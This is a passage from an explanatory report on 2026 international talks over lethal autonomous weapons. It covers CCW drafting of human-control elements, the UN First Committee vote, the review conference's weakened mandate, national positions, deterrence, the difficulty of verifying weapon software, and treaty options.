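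| Human authorisation of important changes to targets or mission settings | Required | Removed |
| New legal review after a weapon is modified | Included | Removed |
| Human control and judgement | Required, with detailed measures | Required, with fewer measures |

In the ICRC's example, the limit to objects that are military by nature would have protected a civilian bus that had carried troops for a while and then returned to ordinary service.

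The United States moved some way towards the majority on human control. In March it refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). In September it accepted "control and human judgment". Earlier drafts had put judgement before control, and OhmyNews reports that Egypt objected to the change. Egypt argued that control is meaningful only if a person has exercised judgement first, and that putting "control" first might let a country claim to comply by fitting a safety device. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China also preferred the old order, while the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea supported the new one.

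Ireland and Norway secured a sentence that partly responds to Egypt. It requires people to use judgement to decide which measures the law demands, and then to carry them out, however control works in a particular weapon. For example, a commander could narrow a drone's search area or shorten its mission. Italy noted that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, so the elements do not require anyone to approve each target.

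Turkey's delegate further limited the text's effect by saying that the word "must" in the elements only reflects obligations a state already has. Other governments could adopt the same reading, since the elements are not binding.

### The vote in the General Assembly

In October 2026 the disarmament question moved to the UN General Assembly's First Committee in New York, where every UN member has a vote and no single state can block a text. The committee approved a draft resolution calling on CCW parties to negotiate additional rules on autonomous weapons, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. According to an Institute for Security Studies article on allAfrica, the opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Burundi, which had opposed the previous year's resolution, abstained, as did the Republic of Congo.

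The full UN General Assembly votes separately on what its committees send it, though some reports describe the committee vote as a vote of the Assembly itself. The Assembly adopted the previous resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), on December 1, 2025. As of December 5, 2026, no plenary vote on the new text had been publicly reported. The outcome is hardly in doubt, since the same countries vote in both places, but neither vote can oblige the CCW to act.

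The figure of 163 also overstates support for a treaty, because a country can favour negotiations without wanting a binding result. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that support a legally binding instrument. By September, 76 had said they were ready to move to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

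The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Khaama Press reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Lex International, 2026), which draws partly on what delegates said in the corridors because the decisive meetings were closed.

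Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the plan were in square brackets, which usually mark disagreement among delegations. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

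On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Apparently nobody could explain the term, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. The treaty's supporters then made several concessions during the night. Under the draft of about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states would negotiate, by consensus, an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but there was no longer a commitment to make it binding. Russia still objected, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

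The conference agreed to that version. Under the new mandate, a group of governmental experts has two years to develop an instrument and will recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one.

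The word "negotiate" probably mattered less than the fight over it suggests, because the 2 a.m. draft also required consensus and Russia could have blocked the final result under either version. Removing "prohibitions and restrictions" may hurt the treaty's supporters more, because opponents can now argue that the experts have no instructions to write any. A voluntary guide to existing law would fit the mandate.

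Løvold's headline blames the United States as well as Russia. The detailed account of the last night describes only Russian objections, but Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) also lists the United States and Israel among the countries that opposed binding rules. Even without Russia's objection, the talks probably would not have produced a treaty mandate.

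### What the main countries want

Russia says that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it has seen no convincing argument for new restrictions. It argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does to civilians, and wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. It also insists that the CCW is the only proper place to discuss the subject, a position that carries little risk for Russia because it can block any text there.

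The United States also holds that existing law is enough. In September its delegation asked for more time, smaller groups of legal and technical experts, and voluntary exchanges about how countries apply the law. There is a reasonable case for this, because states still disagree about basic matters such as when a modified weapon needs a new review. But the United States had just helped remove several passages on such matters. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the *Washington Post* that the United States tends to prefer voluntary guidelines when it wants to keep a military advantage. At the UN on September 22, President Trump rejected any attempt at global control of AI, RTVI reported.

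Israel has said less about its reasons. It praised the September report but stressed that the elements do not settle what form an instrument should take, and it voted against the October resolution.

China welcomed the report and says it supports developing rules within the CCW, under a mandate acceptable to everyone. It was not among the five countries that voted against the resolution. Its support is hard to assess because the ban it has endorsed would cover only the very narrow class of weapons described earlier. A treaty using the September definition would affect far more of China's drones than that ban would.

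India wants the expert group to continue its work without rushing into a treaty. It argues that countries face different security threats, and that rules should not stigmatise new technology or hinder legitimate research. It values the CCW because the major military powers belong to it. It fears that parallel talks would produce conflicting rules. It would also like states to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home.

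Ukraine did not speak in the September debate and was not among October's five opponents, so neither occasion shows what rules it would accept. It seems to have reason to want limits on drones like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia, but also reason to resist limits, because it is testing autonomous weapons itself and is fighting an enemy with more soldiers.

Several smaller military powers and US allies are cautious about a treaty because the major powers might not join it. Singapore accepts that binding rules are the ideal, but says a treaty would hardly be effective if the main makers of these weapons refused to join. Japan and South Korea also stress keeping the major powers in the talks.

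Supporters of a treaty reply that more discussion will not change the opponents' minds. Austria told the September meeting that another mandate to deliberate would settle nothing, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law for itself. Mexico and New Zealand want to resolve the remaining disputes during negotiations. Panama suggested that the experts meet for no more than five days if they were only going to repeat themselves.

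The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, for the legal and ethical reasons given earlier. It adds that weapons built to target soldiers could end up with police forces or criminals. Stop Killer Robots supports a similar ban on weapons that target people and says states could negotiate a treaty in one year. It considers the start date of negotiations more important than the forum.

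### Would limits weaken deterrence?

Governments that face a stronger neighbour have a serious reason to worry about limits on autonomous weapons. If their drones had to stop working whenever they lost contact with an operator, an attacker could plan to disable them by jamming. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have already left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, the simplest autonomous weapons, because they fear Russia. These governments evidently expect mines to help deter or resist an invasion, though they may be wrong.

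How much a limit would weaken deterrence depends on what it forbids. The elements from September would hardly reduce a law-abiding defender's ability to deter an attack. A ban on unpredictable weapons should not reduce it much either, because a threat to sink an invasion fleet is more believable if the weapons reliably attack the fleet.

The ICRC's other proposals would restrict a plan like Hellscape. Autonomous weapons in the Taiwan Strait could still attack warships, even under jamming. But if they were limited to objects that are military by nature, they could not attack civilian ferries carrying troops, and the defenders would need missiles or piloted drones for those. Drones attacking soldiers on the beaches would need a person to choose each target, which is difficult once the radio link fails.

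In the earlier model, a drone force held China's chance of success to 40 percent and raised its losses to 50, so an attack for a prize worth 100 had an expected value of −10. Suppose limits on autonomy raised the chance of success to 45 percent and cut the losses to 47. The expected value would then be 45 − 47 = −2, and deterrence would barely hold. If the limits weakened the drone force much further, deterrence would fail.

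Those figures are based on the assumption that only the defender obeys the limits. If China also gave up autonomous weapons that hunt people, its forces would find it harder to kill the crews who launch Taiwan's drones, which would reduce the defender's loss. Taiwan's legal status is also a problem. The UN does not treat it as a state, so in practice it could not join a CCW protocol, but a ban on transfers could stop countries that had joined from supplying it.

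The deterrence argument is fairly strong against a ban on all autonomous weapons, but weaker against limits that still allow attacks on warships, missiles and radars. Its strength also depends on whether the defender can trust an attacker to follow the same rules.

### Checking software that can change overnight

Inspectors can count missiles and measure their size, but a software update can turn a drone that waits for human approval into an autonomous weapon without changing its hardware.

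In most arms control, inspecting a sample works surprisingly well. If a share c of a country's vehicles breaks the rules and inspectors examine k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is about

1 − (1 − c)ᵏ.

If 5 percent of a large fleet broke the rules, inspecting 60 vehicles would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. But a country could keep the forbidden software on a server and install it across the fleet when a war begins. No vehicle would be breaking the rules during the inspection, so inspectors would find nothing even if they examined the whole fleet.

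Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. They could later check that a drone still had the same version without reading the program. But to learn what the software does, they would need the source code or extensive tests. Turkey has already said that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data. Other states would probably refuse as well, since an enemy who knew how a drone recognised tanks could design better decoys.

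If capability decides what counts, as the chair reads the definition, a state has to declare what its drones can do. Almost any drone with a camera, a powerful enough computer and terminal guidance might gain the ability to select targets through a software update. A treaty that counted every such drone would cover much of the world's stock, but counting only those with the software already installed would make the treaty easy to evade.

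Checking how a weapon was used is more practical than checking what it might do. The secure recorders that Altmann and Sauer propose could help, if countries agreed to install them. Investigators can also learn from wreckage, as with the Russian drones recovered in Ukraine, but they get it only after an attack, and one side often controls it.

Buyers have some power before an international agreement is reached. An Institute for Security Studies article recommends that African governments require suppliers to disclose targeting functions and test results, and to reassess a weapon after its software changes. A large customer could make these requirements a condition of sale, although it would know only about the version it had bought.

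A rule can be useful even when verification is weak. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and most of the laws of war rely on military discipline, prosecution and the fear of reprisals or disgrace. But a state whose survival might depend on the other side's compliance will want stronger assurance, and nobody has yet offered that for autonomous weapons.

### A protocol, a separate treaty or voluntary rules

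A protocol within the CCW would have the best chance of including the countries that make these weapons, but each of them can block it. Stop Killer Robots says Article 8 of the convention may offer a way round this veto. A state can send the UN secretary-general a written proposal for a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, a negotiating conference must follow. By September, 70 parties favoured negotiations, so supporters may already have the majority they need.

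Article 8 can bring states to a conference, but they may not adopt a text there. It says that a conference adopts protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus. Russia could attend and argue that it still had a veto. Some of the 70 states might also hesitate to press ahead without consensus. South Africa, for example, wants a negotiating mandate but praises the CCW for bringing all sides together.

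States could instead write a treaty outside the CCW and adopt it by majority vote. They did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to ban either. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a choice between a strong instrument and consensus, and cites an earlier Austrian warning that adopting a poor definition just to preserve consensus could damage the subject for decades. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that in March the chair of the experts raised the possibility of a breakaway treaty.

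The earlier treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions achieved a good deal without the great powers. Countries that joined the mine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and many states that made or traded these weapons have stopped. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024, and Russia has used both weapons in the war.

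Autonomous weapons fit this model less well. Destroying a mine removes it for good, but a country that deletes targeting software can keep a copy. Armies had also used mines for decades, and campaigners could show governments the people mines had maimed. Autonomous weapons have far fewer documented victims, and armies facing heavy jamming increasingly want these weapons. A separate treaty could still influence exports and make it harder for allies to operate such weapons together, but it would probably not restrain Russia in Ukraine.

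Voluntary rules are the easiest to agree on. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which bans nothing and has no means of enforcement. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, though not Russia or China. The endorsing countries promise to conduct legal reviews of their weapons, test them throughout their service lives, train the people who use them, and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

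The declaration includes some of the same measures that the United States helped remove from the UN text three years later, including careful testing of whether systems work as intended. A government may accept such promises because breaking them has no legal consequences, but they can still be useful. Countries could revise voluntary testing standards as the software changes, whereas revising a treaty would take years. Exchanges of the kind India and the United States propose might show which standards work.

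Countries can withdraw from binding rules too, and the five leaving the mine treaty had only to give six months' notice. But they had to do so publicly and explain themselves to their allies, whereas a government can stop following a voluntary declaration without telling anyone. Norway and Switzerland are open to binding prohibitions for the clearest cases and voluntary guidance for the rest. The November mandate allows this combination if no state objects.
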